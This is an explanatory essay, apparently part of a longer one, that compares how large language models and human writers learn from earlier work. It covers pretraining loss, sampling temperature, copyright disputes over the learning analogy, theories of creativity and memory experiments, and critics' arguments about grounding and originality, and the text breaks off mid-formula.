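# Learning from others' work: language models and human creators compared

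## What a language model and a person each do with earlier work

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what text comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing text, called training data, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Novelists, journalists and scholars wrote much of that text, and nobody asked their permission. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, and that most of them challenge the training itself.

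One answer to the complaint is that writers also learn from other writers' books and then produce their own, and nobody thinks they need permission to learn. This is the learning analogy, the claim that training a model on existing works is like a person learning from them in the ways that matter. Donald Trump relied on it in a speech on AI policy in July 2025. In *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, Smit (2026), a jurist at Leiden, finds it among users, lawyers, politicians and engineers, and regards it as a metaphor that people have begun to take literally. Other critics point to differences in scale, word-for-word memory, how new work comes about and who is doing the learning.

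The opening sentence of Franz Kafka's novella *The Metamorphosis* can illustrate roughly what a language model and a person each do with earlier work. It is about a man who wakes up to discover that he has become an enormous insect, and in one English translation it begins, "As Gregor Samsa awoke that morning from uneasy dreams".

### The sentence in training

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. A program first cuts Kafka's sentence into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about three quarters of a word. The program will probably keep "Morning" whole but may split a rare name like "Samsa" into several tokens.

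Suppose the model has received the words as far as "uneasy". It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: some to "sleep", some to "dreams", a sliver to nearly everything else. The next word in the book is "dreams", and the size of the error depends only on the probability the model gave that word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define this error, the cross-entropy loss, in a form that fits on one line:

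loss = −log p(correct next token | all the tokens before it)

The lower the probability the model assigned to the actual next word, the larger the loss. If "dreams" had a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). At 0.2 it is 1.6, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

The same calculation runs at every position in the text, using the author's actual words as context rather than the model's own guesses. The training program averages the losses over a batch of text, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that average, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on trillions of tokens, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Kafka's opening sentence would be one line in one of those sequences, so it would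 have very little effect on the weights.

Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the correct answer to each prediction. Predicting well takes several kinds of knowledge, though. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies, where the model must then predict the word "flowers", and another that names *A Room of One's Own*, where it must predict the author. Training on Kafka's line could strengthen the link between waking and dreams, or between "Gregor" and "Samsa". If the line appears often enough, the model may also learn to reproduce it word for word.

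Each training step slightly changes the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper write that these weights store information about the training data, but not in the way a database stores records, and that even the people who build a model typically cannot say where in it a given piece of information is stored. They accept "learns" as a useful word as long as nobody takes it too literally.

### From predictions to prose

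A trained model returns probabilities, and a separate procedure has to pick a token from them. The obvious rule, always taking the most probable one, gives generic and repetitive text. Drawing tokens strictly in proportion to their probability has the opposite fault: each odd word is unlikely, but there are so many odd words that some get in and spoil the sentence. The usual compromise is a setting with the name "temperature". The model first gives every candidate token a raw score, and the procedure divides those scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the leading candidates and a temperature above 1 evens them out. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the prompt "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

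| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The sampling procedure draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the variety in a model's answers comes from the draw. The same prompt can give "Potter" after "Harry" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

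After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a very useful assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. They then show it pairs of answers that people have marked as better and worse, and adjust it towards the better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a method for mathematics and code, in which developers reward answers that pass a check. These examples and ratings, as well as the books, therefore influence the prose that a user sees.

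A user can also paste *The Metamorphosis* into a prompt and ask for something similar. The story then influences what the model writes without changing its weights. Jurafsky and Martin call this "in-context learning". The lawsuits and the learning analogy are mostly about training, which does change the weights.

### The sentence in a reader

Gabriel García Márquez first read Kafka's sentence as a student in Bogotá, when a friend lent him a book of the stories. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him recalling that it "almost knocked me off the bed". He had not known that a writer was free to do such a thing. He presumably read the sentence in Spanish, so the words that struck him were not the English ones above.

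In training, an improbable word produces a large loss, which is a counterpart to surprise. But the loss measures only how improbable the word was in that place. A single line was enough to surprise García Márquez about what fiction permits.

Readers also spread their attention unevenly. In Literary Hub's *On the Iconic First Line of One Hundred Years of Solitude*, an essayist remembers picking up García Márquez's own novel in an Amsterdam bookshop, reading to the end of the first page, and then going back to read the first sentence again. In pretraining every token in a batch enters the average on the same terms. (Most current models do have a component with the name "attention", which weighs how much each part of the input bears on the prediction. The word has a narrower meaning there.)

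A reader's understanding of a sentence depends on their knowledge and memories. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a review of research on memory, describes how existing concepts, expertise and records of past events shape how a person understands what is happening now. García Márquez brought memories of his grandmother to his reading of Kafka. Caro writes in *Kafka and Latin American literature* that Kafka's matter-of-fact narration matched the way she had talked about the most curious things when García Márquez was a child.

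Some of what a reader brings to a text comes from earlier reading, which does resemble a language model's training. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin calculate that a child has to learn seven to ten words a day to reach an adult vocabulary by age twenty. Research suggests that children learn most of these words as a by-product of reading, and at some ages their vocabularies grow faster than they encounter new words. The textbook's explanation is that each word a child reads also strengthens the child's grasp of associated words.

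Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events a person lived through, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge of facts, words and concepts, not tied to the occasion of learning it. In *Gabriel García Márquez on the Magic of Juan Rulfo*, García Márquez draws on episodic memory when he recalls the night he spent reading Kafka in a shabby student boarding house. Knowing that Gregor Samsa turns into an insect is semantic memory, and plenty of people know it without remembering when they learned it.

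The division between episodic and semantic memory is not clean. Addis and Szpunar (2024), in *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, point out that Endel Tulving, the psychologist who proposed it, thought of it as a "pretheoretical" first step and left open the possibility that both kinds of memory were expressions of one system. An episodic memory can also become semantic. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* gives the case of an accident in early childhood that a family has recounted so often that the victim knows all about it but cannot recall it. García Márquez told the Kafka story more than once, and he may have ended up remembering his account of the event rather than the event itself.

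The analogy between model training and human learning is strongest for semantic memory, or general knowledge. People often build this knowledge from statistical regularities across many experiences, according to *The dependence of children’s generalization on episodic memory varies with age*, and a model's weights encode regularities across many texts. Pretraining has no obvious counterpart to episodic memory, such as a person's memory of a particular boarding house.

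The psychologist Fergus Craik, whose view Addis and Szpunar report, argues that people forget specific facts, such as names, as readily as they forget specific events. They also use general knowledge to rebuild part of what they do recall. A reader may forget Kafka's sentence entirely and still feel free to write that way.

### Influence, style, imitation, copying, plagiarism

People use these five words loosely, and the dispute over training turns on the differences between them. García Márquez supplies an example for each.

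Influence means that an earlier work changes what a later writer makes, whether or not the two works look alike. Caro reports that García Márquez is supposed to have written his first short story the day after he read *The Metamorphosis*. It is about a man whose mother put him in a coffin as a child, while he was still alive. The timing is suspiciously neat, but the influence is plausible, even though the story uses neither Kafka's plot nor his insect.

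Style is the way a writer habitually writes, as distinct from what they write about. For example, the Virginia Quarterly Review's introduction to an interview with García Márquez singles out the colloquial Caribbean flavour of *The Autumn of the Patriarch*. Imitation is copying another writer's style closely enough for a reader to recognise it. In the interview, García Márquez admits that he had to work hard to avoid imitating William Faulkner when he drafted his early novel *Leaf Storm*.

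Copying reproduces the words themselves. García Márquez said that he could recite the whole of *Pedro Páramo*, a short novel by the Mexican writer Juan Rulfo, forwards and backwards without an appreciable mistake. If he had typed it out from memory, he would have made a copy. But Lemley and Cooper explain that under United States law, a text can infringe copyright without being identical to the original, if it is substantially similar.

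Plagiarism is presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own, which García Márquez would have done by publishing that typescript under his name. It is a wrong about credit, so someone can infringe copyright without plagiarising. A pirate edition of *Pedro Páramo* with Rulfo's name on the cover infringes copyright, but it isn't plagiarism because it credits him.

Anyone can check for copying or imitation by comparing two texts, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Establishing influence also requires knowing how the later text was produced, and establishing plagiarism requires showing that someone took credit for another's work.

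### Three claims in one

The learning analogy conflates three claims: that a model and a person do the same sort of thing with earlier work, that what they make is equally creative, and that law and custom should treat them alike. People move from one claim to another without noticing, but none of them follows from the others.

A pupil and a pocket calculator both give 144 as the answer to twelve times twelve, but their processes have little in common, and a teacher can consistently ban the calculator from the exam. Two pupils can read the same novels in the same way, yet one goes on to write well and the other badly. If the worse writer stole the novels from a shop, the two will also be treated differently, even though they read them in the same way. Two things can also be treated equally without being alike. Smit notes that when an employee writes something for a company, the company can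 legally count as its author, although everyone knows that the company did not write it.

Two American judges showed in June 2025 how easily the claims blur. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called that analogy "inapt", because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. His point about the market would stand even if training worked exactly like reading, though he also doubted that models read as people do. Smit allows that Alsup may have meant only that training and human learning are similar enough for the law to treat alike, but faults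 him for not arguing it.

Deciding to treat models and people alike also doesn't settle how to treat them. Brauneis (2025), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, thinks the rules should be the same for both but reaches a quite different conclusion from Alsup. He observes that American law has no blanket fair-use exemption for educating human authors. They end up paying, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from, so treating a model like a human student would mean paying for the books used to train it.

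## The case that both create by recombining what they absorbed

People who believe that a model and a person do the same sort of thing with earlier work usually rely on the recombination view of creativity. It holds that people make all new ideas by combining and altering material they have absorbed from experience and from earlier works. If human creativity is no more than that, a program that combines and alters what it absorbed from books seems much less alien.

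### From Hume to Boden

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that the mind's creative power comes down to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience provide, even though thought seems to have no limits and can imagine monsters or the far reaches of space. Anyone who knows gold and mountains, for example, can imagine a golden mountain without having seen one.

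Hume claimed that even the grandest idea breaks down into simple ones that copy earlier perceptions. People form the idea of God, for example, by taking the goodness and wisdom they find in their own minds and enlarging them without limit. He also observed that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so a blind man has no notion of colour. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea with some other origin.

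Hume gave a counterexample to his own claim that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. He imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one and is shown the rest in order from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade, but he dismissed the case as too unusual to matter. It does suggest that a mind can fill a gap between known examples, as statistical models often do, and this is not quite the same as combining two of them.

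In *Tradition and the Individual Talent* (1919), the poet T. S. Eliot similarly described the poet's mind as a receptacle that stores up "numberless feelings, phrases, images" until the ones that can form a new compound are present together. He compared the mind to a strip of platinum that makes two gases combine into an acid, which contains no platinum and leaves the metal unchanged. He also thought that the most individual parts of a poet's work are often those in which the influence of dead poets is strongest.

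The passage suits defenders of the learning analogy very well, but Eliot attached conditions to it. He wrote that a poet has to acquire tradition through "great labour", that much of the writing of poetry must be conscious and deliberate, and that bad poets tend to be unconscious where they should be conscious. He saw poetry as an escape from personality, but added that only people who have a personality know what it is to want to escape from it.

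In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick turned the idea into a testable theory. He defined creative thinking as combining associated elements in new ways that are useful or meet some requirement, and he thought the result was more creative the more distant the elements had been. On hearing "table", one person thinks of "chair" at once and then of little else, while another associates the two words less strongly but goes on to more distant words. Mednick expected the second person to be more creative. His Remote Associates Test gives people three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, such as "figure" for "eight", "skate" and "stick".

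The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden treated combination as only one of three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the idea of a golden mountain. Exploratory creativity finds something that the rules of an existing style allow but nobody has yet made. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples is Arnold Schoenberg's decision to write music without a home key. García Márquez's shock at Kafka partly fits this third kind, because he discovered that a rule he had taken for granted in fiction was optional.

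Niazi (2026), in *Beyond mimicry*, uses the distinction against AI, claiming that current systems are impressive at recombining learned patterns but cannot restructure a problem. Niazi assumes this rather than demonstrating it, so it is weak evidence. A defender of the recombination view can also reply that a changed rule is an old rule with a piece removed or replaced, which Hume's list already covers. This reply works, but it requires a very broad definition of "recombination".

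### Memory as raw material

Hume and Eliot relied on introspection. Psychologists have since looked for evidence that people build new ideas out of memories. Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis made the leading proposal in 2007, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. They suggested that people imagine events by retrieving details from different past experiences and recombining them into a new scene. Someone who pictures next week's dinner might take a friend's face from one occasion and a restaurant from another.

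*Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which participants had to imagine events by recombining details from their own experiences. This stopped them from passing off a whole memory as a new event. According to *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults’ episodic simulation*, damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, affects people's memory of past events and their ability to imagine future ones in similar ways.

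*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a 2014 review, points out that the hypothesis does not explain why amnesic patients with hippocampal damage also have such trouble finding their way around. *Time in mind* describes another account, in which the shared ability is shifting one's perspective away from the present, whether to another time, place or person's mind.

Imagining a dinner also takes little creativity. Some amnesic patients do badly on standard creativity tests, but they usually have trouble both acquiring general knowledge and remembering events, so either problem could explain their low scores. Madore, Addis and Schacter (2015), in *Creativity and Memory*, therefore tried to change how healthy people used their memory for events, to see whether their ideas changed too.

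In the first experiment, 23 young adults came to the laboratory twice, about a week apart. On each visit they watched a short video of a man and a woman doing things around a house. On one visit an interviewer asked them to close their eyes and describe the setting, the people and the actions in as much detail as they could. On the other visit they gave only general impressions. After each interview, which took about five minutes, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as wearing a safety pin as an earring, and raters counted the distinct categories of feasible uses.

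Detailed recall raised the number of uses people listed by about a fifth. It did not raise the number of ordinary associations the same people listed for an object (49.83 after detailed recall and 52.83 after general impressions), so the training had not just made them more talkative. In a second experiment, which replaced the general impressions with arithmetic, another 23 people also listed more uses after detailed recall. They took Mednick's test as well, and solved 7.83 of 30 items after the training and 6.91 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

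Madore, Jing and Schacter (2016), in *Divergent creative thinking in young and older adults*, found the same benefit in people aged 64 to 87. The paper also reports a harder test of the recombination view, in which young adults listed the consequences of impossible situations, such as people being able to fly unaided. Nobody has memories of flying unaided, so participants could not simply recall an answer. They then marked each idea as old, if they had known it before, or new. The training raised the number of new ideas by 7 on average and left the number of old ones almost unchanged.

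The training produced more ideas but not better ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters gave the uses an average of 2.25 for creativity after the training and 2.30 without it. For the consequences, the averages were 2.54 and 2.56.

In *Evaluating the effects of episodic and semantic memory induction procedures*, however, Ahmed, Pauly-Takacs and Abraham (2023) tested three exercises with younger and older adults and found that none reliably increased the number, variety or originality of people's ideas. Participants recalled events from their own lives in the first experiment, imagined stories about themselves from pairs of unrelated words in the second, and did the original video training in the third.

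| Experiment | Participants | What raters counted | After recall training | After comparison task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madore and colleagues, 2015, first | 23 young adults | categories of uses, five objects | 34.48 | 28.57 |
| Madore and colleagues, 2015, second | 23 young adults | categories of uses, five objects | 26.57 | 23.09 |
| Madore and colleagues, 2016, first | 23 young and 23 older adults | categories of uses, five objects | 29.17 | 24.76 |
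| Madore and colleagues, 2016, second | 32 young adults | categories of consequences, five situations | 44.34 | 41.19 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, third | 36 young adults | categories of uses, per object | 4.95 | 5.10 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, third | 30 older adults | categories of uses, per object | 6.73 | 6.31 |

The failure is not decisive. Ahmed and colleagues did not check, as the original team had, that the training made people recall or imagine other events in more detail. Their comparison task also included questions about the video, some designed to draw on general knowledge. Nor were they neutral, since one of them had already criticised the original paper's methods and terminology in a commentary with the same title, *Creativity and Memory* (Abraham, 2016). But all the positive results in the table come from one group of researchers and fairly small samples.

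The results for older adults are a further difficulty. Memory for events typically declines with age, and in the first two experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, older participants gave a smaller share of event-specific details. Yet in the third experiment they scored higher than younger participants on every measure of creative thinking. Without training, they came up with 7.59 uses per object, compared with 5.81 for the younger participants. If new ideas depended heavily on the details of remembered events, the older participants would probably have done worse. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that older people may draw on a larger stock of general knowledge.

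### New ideas and recalled ones

In *To create or to recall?*, Benedek, Jauk and colleagues (2014) asked 35 adults in a brain scanner to think of unusual uses for 15 objects. Participants had a minute for each object and said each use aloud as they thought of it. Afterwards they sorted their answers into old ideas and new ones. Using a car tyre as a swing would normally be an old idea, and using it as a picture frame might be a new one. On average, each person gave 48.34 old ideas and 37.02 new ones. Early in each minute, most ideas were old. Raters who did not know which ideas were new judged the new ones more creative.

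The researchers expected the memory regions of the medial temporal lobe to be more active before an old idea than before a new one, but they found no significant difference. In the left hippocampus, the signal rose by an average of 0.14 per cent over its baseline in both cases. But the left inferior parietal cortex was more active in the four seconds before a new idea. Other studies connect that region with recalling past events and imagining future ones.

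Failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists, and the parietal region has several functions. Some of the "new" ideas may also have been memories that the participants did not recognise as memories (cryptomnesia). Still, the finding fits the recombination view well, since people seem to search their memories both when they invent a use and when they recall one.

The timing of people's ideas also suggests that they draw on memory. Hass and Beaty (2018), in *Use or Consequences*, found that ideas come quickly at first and then at an exponentially slowing rate, as they do when people list animals from memory. But participants took longer to name a first consequence of an impossible situation than a first use for an object. Hass and Beaty had predicted this delay because the consequences task may need reasoning as well as memory. Someone who lists what would change if nobody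 needed sleep has to work out what follows, and may do so before combining any memories.

### The argument applied to language models

With this material, a defender of the learning analogy can argue as follows:

1. People create new work by recombining and altering material that they have absorbed from experience and earlier works.
2. Language models create new text by recombining and altering material that they have absorbed from their training data.
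3. If two makers both create by recombining and altering what they have absorbed, they do the same thing with earlier work.
4. Therefore, people and language models do the same thing with earlier work.

The experiments give decent support to a modest version of Premise 1, that people draw on memory when they have new ideas, but less to the stronger claim that people do nothing else. Eliot's deliberate labour and the reasoning that Hass and Beaty describe are both part of making something, and neither obviously consists of combining stored pieces.

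Premise 2, about models, is in one sense easy to establish. A model writes with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and training on existing text has set the weights it uses to choose among them. It can still easily write a sentence that nobody has written before, using words that appear thousands of times in its training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of twenty tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ of them. Nearly all the possible sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in the training data.

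Post-training complicates premise 2 a little. When developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, the model learns from its own attempts as well as from other people's texts. People learn by practice too, so this doesn't undermine the learning analogy, but it does mean that recombining earlier works doesn't fully describe what a model has learned to do.

Premise 3 is a general claim, not one specifically about people or models. The inference from "both recombine" to "both do the same thing" depends on it, and it is by far the hardest of the three premises to defend.

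### Whether "recombination" covers too much

In a loose sense, almost anything that takes an input recombines it. A photocopier that enlarges a page augments its material, in Hume's terms, and a blender compounds its ingredients. A kaleidoscope makes patterns that nobody has seen before from the same few pieces of coloured glass. In this sense, premises 1 and 2 are true, but premise 3 is absurd because it implies that a novelist and a kaleidoscope do the same thing.

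The loose reading also makes premise 1 too hard to refute. If a critic offers a counterexample, such as the missing shade of blue or Schoenberg's music, a defender can redescribe it as old material with something added or taken away. Hume invited his opponents to find an exception, but it is hard to see what could count as one when the permitted operations are so broad. Because the premise would fit every possible poem, it explains very little about how people write poems.

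A stricter reading has the opposite problem, because it makes premise 3 much more plausible but premise 2 harder to defend. For Schacter and Addis, recombination means taking details from particular remembered events and building a new scene from them. Two makers who both did that would have a lot in common, but pretraining has no obvious counterpart to a person's memory of a particular event. Hume's version has a similar difficulty, because his raw materials were sensations and feelings, and a model trained on text alone has only other people's words for them.

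The argument works only if a single definition of "recombination" excludes a kaleidoscope but includes both a novelist and a language model.

### Whether the mechanisms match in detail

The natural reply is that models and people recombine in the same way, unlike a kaleidoscope, which has learned nothing about its bits of glass. People and models have both learned from a great many examples which things go together, and both use that knowledge to produce something that fits a new context.

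Mednick's theory gives this reply some support. A person whose first association is much stronger than all the others resembles a language model sampling at a low temperature. Mednick's creative person, who on hearing "table" is not much more likely to think of "chair" than of more distant words, is more like a model sampling at a high temperature.

One difficulty with the comparison is that a high temperature lets in nonsense along with remote associations, whereas Mednick counted a combination as creative only if it was useful. A creator therefore also needs a way to reject useless combinations. Benedek and colleagues found that activity in part of the left frontal lobe rose with the rated creativity of an idea. They suggest that this region helps to hold back obvious answers, although they did not measure that directly. In a model, post-training may do part of this job by making poor answers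 less probable in advance, and drafting and checking an answer before giving it may do more. Whether these processes resolve the difficulty depends on whether either works like a person's judgement, which is an open question.

Comparing finished lists of ideas would not show whether people and models produce them by the same mechanism. When listing uses for a tyre, people tend to start with familiar ones and reach the unfamiliar ones later. A model might produce its list in the same order, but it could have picked up that order from lists that people wrote.

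Experiments that interfere with the process in both people and models would give better evidence. Recall training makes this possible in people, because it changes how they use one kind of memory and researchers can then measure the effect on their ideas. Researchers could do something comparable to a model by removing certain works from its training data, or by suppressing particular associations inside it, and then counting its new ideas. If the two mechanisms match, losing one kind of stored material should harm the model's ideas in roughly the way that losing the corresponding kind of memory harms a person's. People and models should also make similar mistakes and benefit from similar help.

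The human half of that comparison is still unsettled, and the learning analogy would be stronger if the recall-training results turned out to be wrong. Those results suggest that people's new ideas draw on memories of particular events, which is where models and people seem least alike. If older adults instead do well because they know more about the world in general, then human invention relies more on semantic memory, where the analogy is strongest. Ahmed and colleagues do not establish this, since their word-association exercises did not help people have ideas either, and in one experiment left older adults with fewer. Even if it were true, it would show only that people and models both create with the help of learned associations, and people might do much else as well.

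## The case that the likeness is superficial

Critics of the learning analogy can grant that people and models both use learned associations to make new things. But they think this is a small part of what a writer does, and that the comparison works only if one ignores the rest.

Part of the critics' case is that a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, can store some passages word for word, and writes by picking one token after another. Researchers can measure all of this, and the critics may turn out to be right about only some of it.

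The other part concerns what a person brings to writing besides earlier works, such as a childhood, a body or a wish to say something. Critics use it to dispute both the claim that people and models make things in the same way and the claim that what they make has the same value. Refuting one of these claims does not necessarily refute the other.

### Originals and imitations

The English poet Edward Young made an early version of the critics' case in *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759). He divided writing into originals, which imitate nature, and imitations, which imitate other authors. An original "grows, it is not made", he wrote, while imitations are a kind of manufacture out of "pre-existent materials not their own". He complained that imitation turns a hundred books into one. According to Dózsai, in *Novelties or "Common Maxims"*, the essay significantly influenced Romanticism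 in England, Germany and France.

Young rejected only part of the recombination view. He conceded that even the most gifted painter can show only what he or other people have seen, though he may compound, raise or adorn it, operations that nearly match Hume's list. But he objected to recombining other people's books. He wanted writers to feed on Homer but put him out of mind when they wrote, and to imitate "not the Composition, but the Man" by taking their material from nature, as Homer had. A model trained on text can't do this, because it has only compositions to learn from.

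Young also thought that genius came from heaven and that poetry contained mysteries that people should admire rather than explain. Boden, who counts combination among her three kinds of creativity, warned against treating creativity as a mystery. Doing so is also a poor basis for contrasting people with machines, because nobody can show that models create differently without explaining how people create.

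### The first work

Young remarked that the first ancient writers deserved no credit for being original, since they had nobody to imitate. His remark suggests a short argument:

1. Suppose that every work comes entirely from earlier works.
2. People have been making works for a finite time, so there was a first one.
3. The first work had no earlier works to come from.
4. Therefore, at least one work came from something else.

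This argument refutes the claim that art comes only from art. A defender of the learning analogy needs something close to that claim to say that a writer has no source of material that a text-trained model lacks. The argument doesn't refute Hume, who counted experience as raw material. On his view, the first storyteller could recombine memories of hunts, dreams and quarrels.

The conclusion holds even if storytelling grew out of gossip and mimicry so gradually that no story was the first, just as nobody was the first speaker of English. Gossip and mimicry aren't earlier works of art. A better objection is that the argument concerns the distant past, and writers since then might have relied entirely on earlier works. Young answered that human souls are equal in all periods, but he asserted this without proving it. Some everyday evidence does support him, since the first writer to put a telephone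 in a story couldn't have taken it from an earlier story.

A program can learn without predecessors when there is a clear test of whether it has won. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules, without studying human games. It played 44 million games in training, according to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*. Fiction has no such test, but the first storytellers could see when their audience lost interest, and they could presumably tell when their own stories bored them.

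### A life as well as a library

Chiang thinks a work is new because it comes from its maker's "unique life experience" and reaches its audience at a particular moment in their lives. García Márquez fits this description well, since Kafka's book reminded him of his grandmother, whom he knew from his own life and not from the book.

One reply is that text records a great deal of human life, in memoirs and love letters for example. García Márquez's grandmother has been written about too, so a model can learn about her. Language can also substitute for a missing sense to a surprising extent. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do, though Hume believed that a blind man has no notion of colour.

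Xu and colleagues tested how far the reply holds for models. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a "flower" is, had no direct connection with the senses. Others covered how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving one's torso. The team compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

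| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models differed most from people on the scales that depend most on having a body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on scales related to vision, which suggests that other kinds of training data can supply some of what text leaves out.

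All four models are now old, but newer ones show a related gap. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and word association. The models gave more word associations and fewer answers about emotions and other inner states than people who had done the same task.

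The team also checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model scored 0.38, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30. The team estimates that two groups of people would score about 0.97. Larger models did not reliably do better, and neither training on images nor rewording the instructions closed the gap.

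Yet the same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly they related a word to emotion, touch, morality and so on. The best model then scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people. The models had evidently learned from text which words go with which feelings. But they did not bring up those feelings unprompted the way people do, and writers mostly have to think of such things without being asked.

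This is a difference of process, but it is harder to say that a missing body causes it. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without post-training were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap comes from how developers turn a model into an assistant. Listing associations is also very different from writing a story, although *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on a writing tool built into smart glasses, reviews studies with a similar pattern, in which stories by models can be rich in perceptual detail but tend to lack psychological depth.

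Some models now learn from sound as well as text and images. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) proposes putting generative models into robots so that the models could learn from the effects of their own actions. This is only a proposal, but if it worked, critics could no longer say that a model has only other people's accounts of the world.

Human writers also rely on other people's accounts. Stephen Crane had never been in a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, his novel about a soldier in the American Civil War. A critic can answer that Crane had at least been frightened, cold and tired, and could draw on those experiences to describe a battle.

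### Resisting and misreading

People can also react against the earlier works they absorb. The literary critic Harold Bloom (1973), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, argued that one strong poet always influences another through a misreading. In his account, a young poet loves an older poem but resents it because it seems to leave nothing more to say. The young poet follows it up to a point, then insists that it took a wrong turn there, whether or not it did. This "creative correction", as Bloom called it, makes room for a new poem. He thought Milton had inhibited later English poets more than anyone, and quoted Keats's remark about Milton, "Life to him would be Death to me." García Márquez's effort not to sound like Faulkner in *Leaf Storm* is a milder case.

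Pretraining discourages a model from departing from earlier writers, because it rewards the model for matching Kafka's words and never for deciding that he should have written different ones. A user can ask for a story that challenges Kafka, and the result may be good, but the idea of challenging him came from the user. Developers could also reward departures from known works in post-training, but a reward for novelty would be a poor substitute for the resentment a writer might feel toward a predecessor such as Milton.

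If Bloom is right, some poets use earlier works in a way that pretraining does not. But his theory is too narrow for the critics' argument. He meant it to describe strong Western poets since the Renaissance, and said that weaker poets take over influences in a more generous spirit. He also quotes Ben Jonson, who advised poets to choose one excellent poet and imitate him until the copy might be mistaken for the original. Jonson felt no anxiety about this, so if he was creative, people can create without resisting their predecessors.

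There is also a problem of evidence. Bloom inferred misreadings from finished poems, and poets can't simply confirm them, because people are often poor witnesses to their own influences. Bloom himself described misreading among weaker poets as "almost unconscious". Young reported that most distinguished authors had at some time been startled by their own writing, as if by a meteor, and he suspected that this was how the fable of poetic inspiration got about. Someone who can't tell where a line came from can't testify to having resisted its source. Nor can they testify to having merely absorbed it, so the weakness of such reports doesn't favour the learning analogy either. (Writers can take responsibility for an influence they have recognised, but that bears more on how to treat them than on how they write.)

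### Choices and reasons

Chiang says that art results from making many choices. A writer makes roughly ten thousand of them in a ten-thousand-word story, while a person who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to make the rest. It can average the choices that other writers made, which produces bland prose, or mimic one writer, which produces derivative prose.

In this argument, Chiang counts the choices made by users. He allows that a person could make art with an image generator by making enough choices, and mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. If only the number of selections mattered, a language model would do rather well, because it makes about 13,000 in a ten-thousand-word story, one per token.

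The claim about averaging is about models, and taken literally it is wrong. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language overview of the technology, calls it a myth and cites Chiang by name. Suppose that after a certain opening, 70 per cent of writers continue with "door" and 30 per cent with "letter". The two words have no average. A model's expected loss is

−0.7 log p(door) − 0.3 log p(letter)

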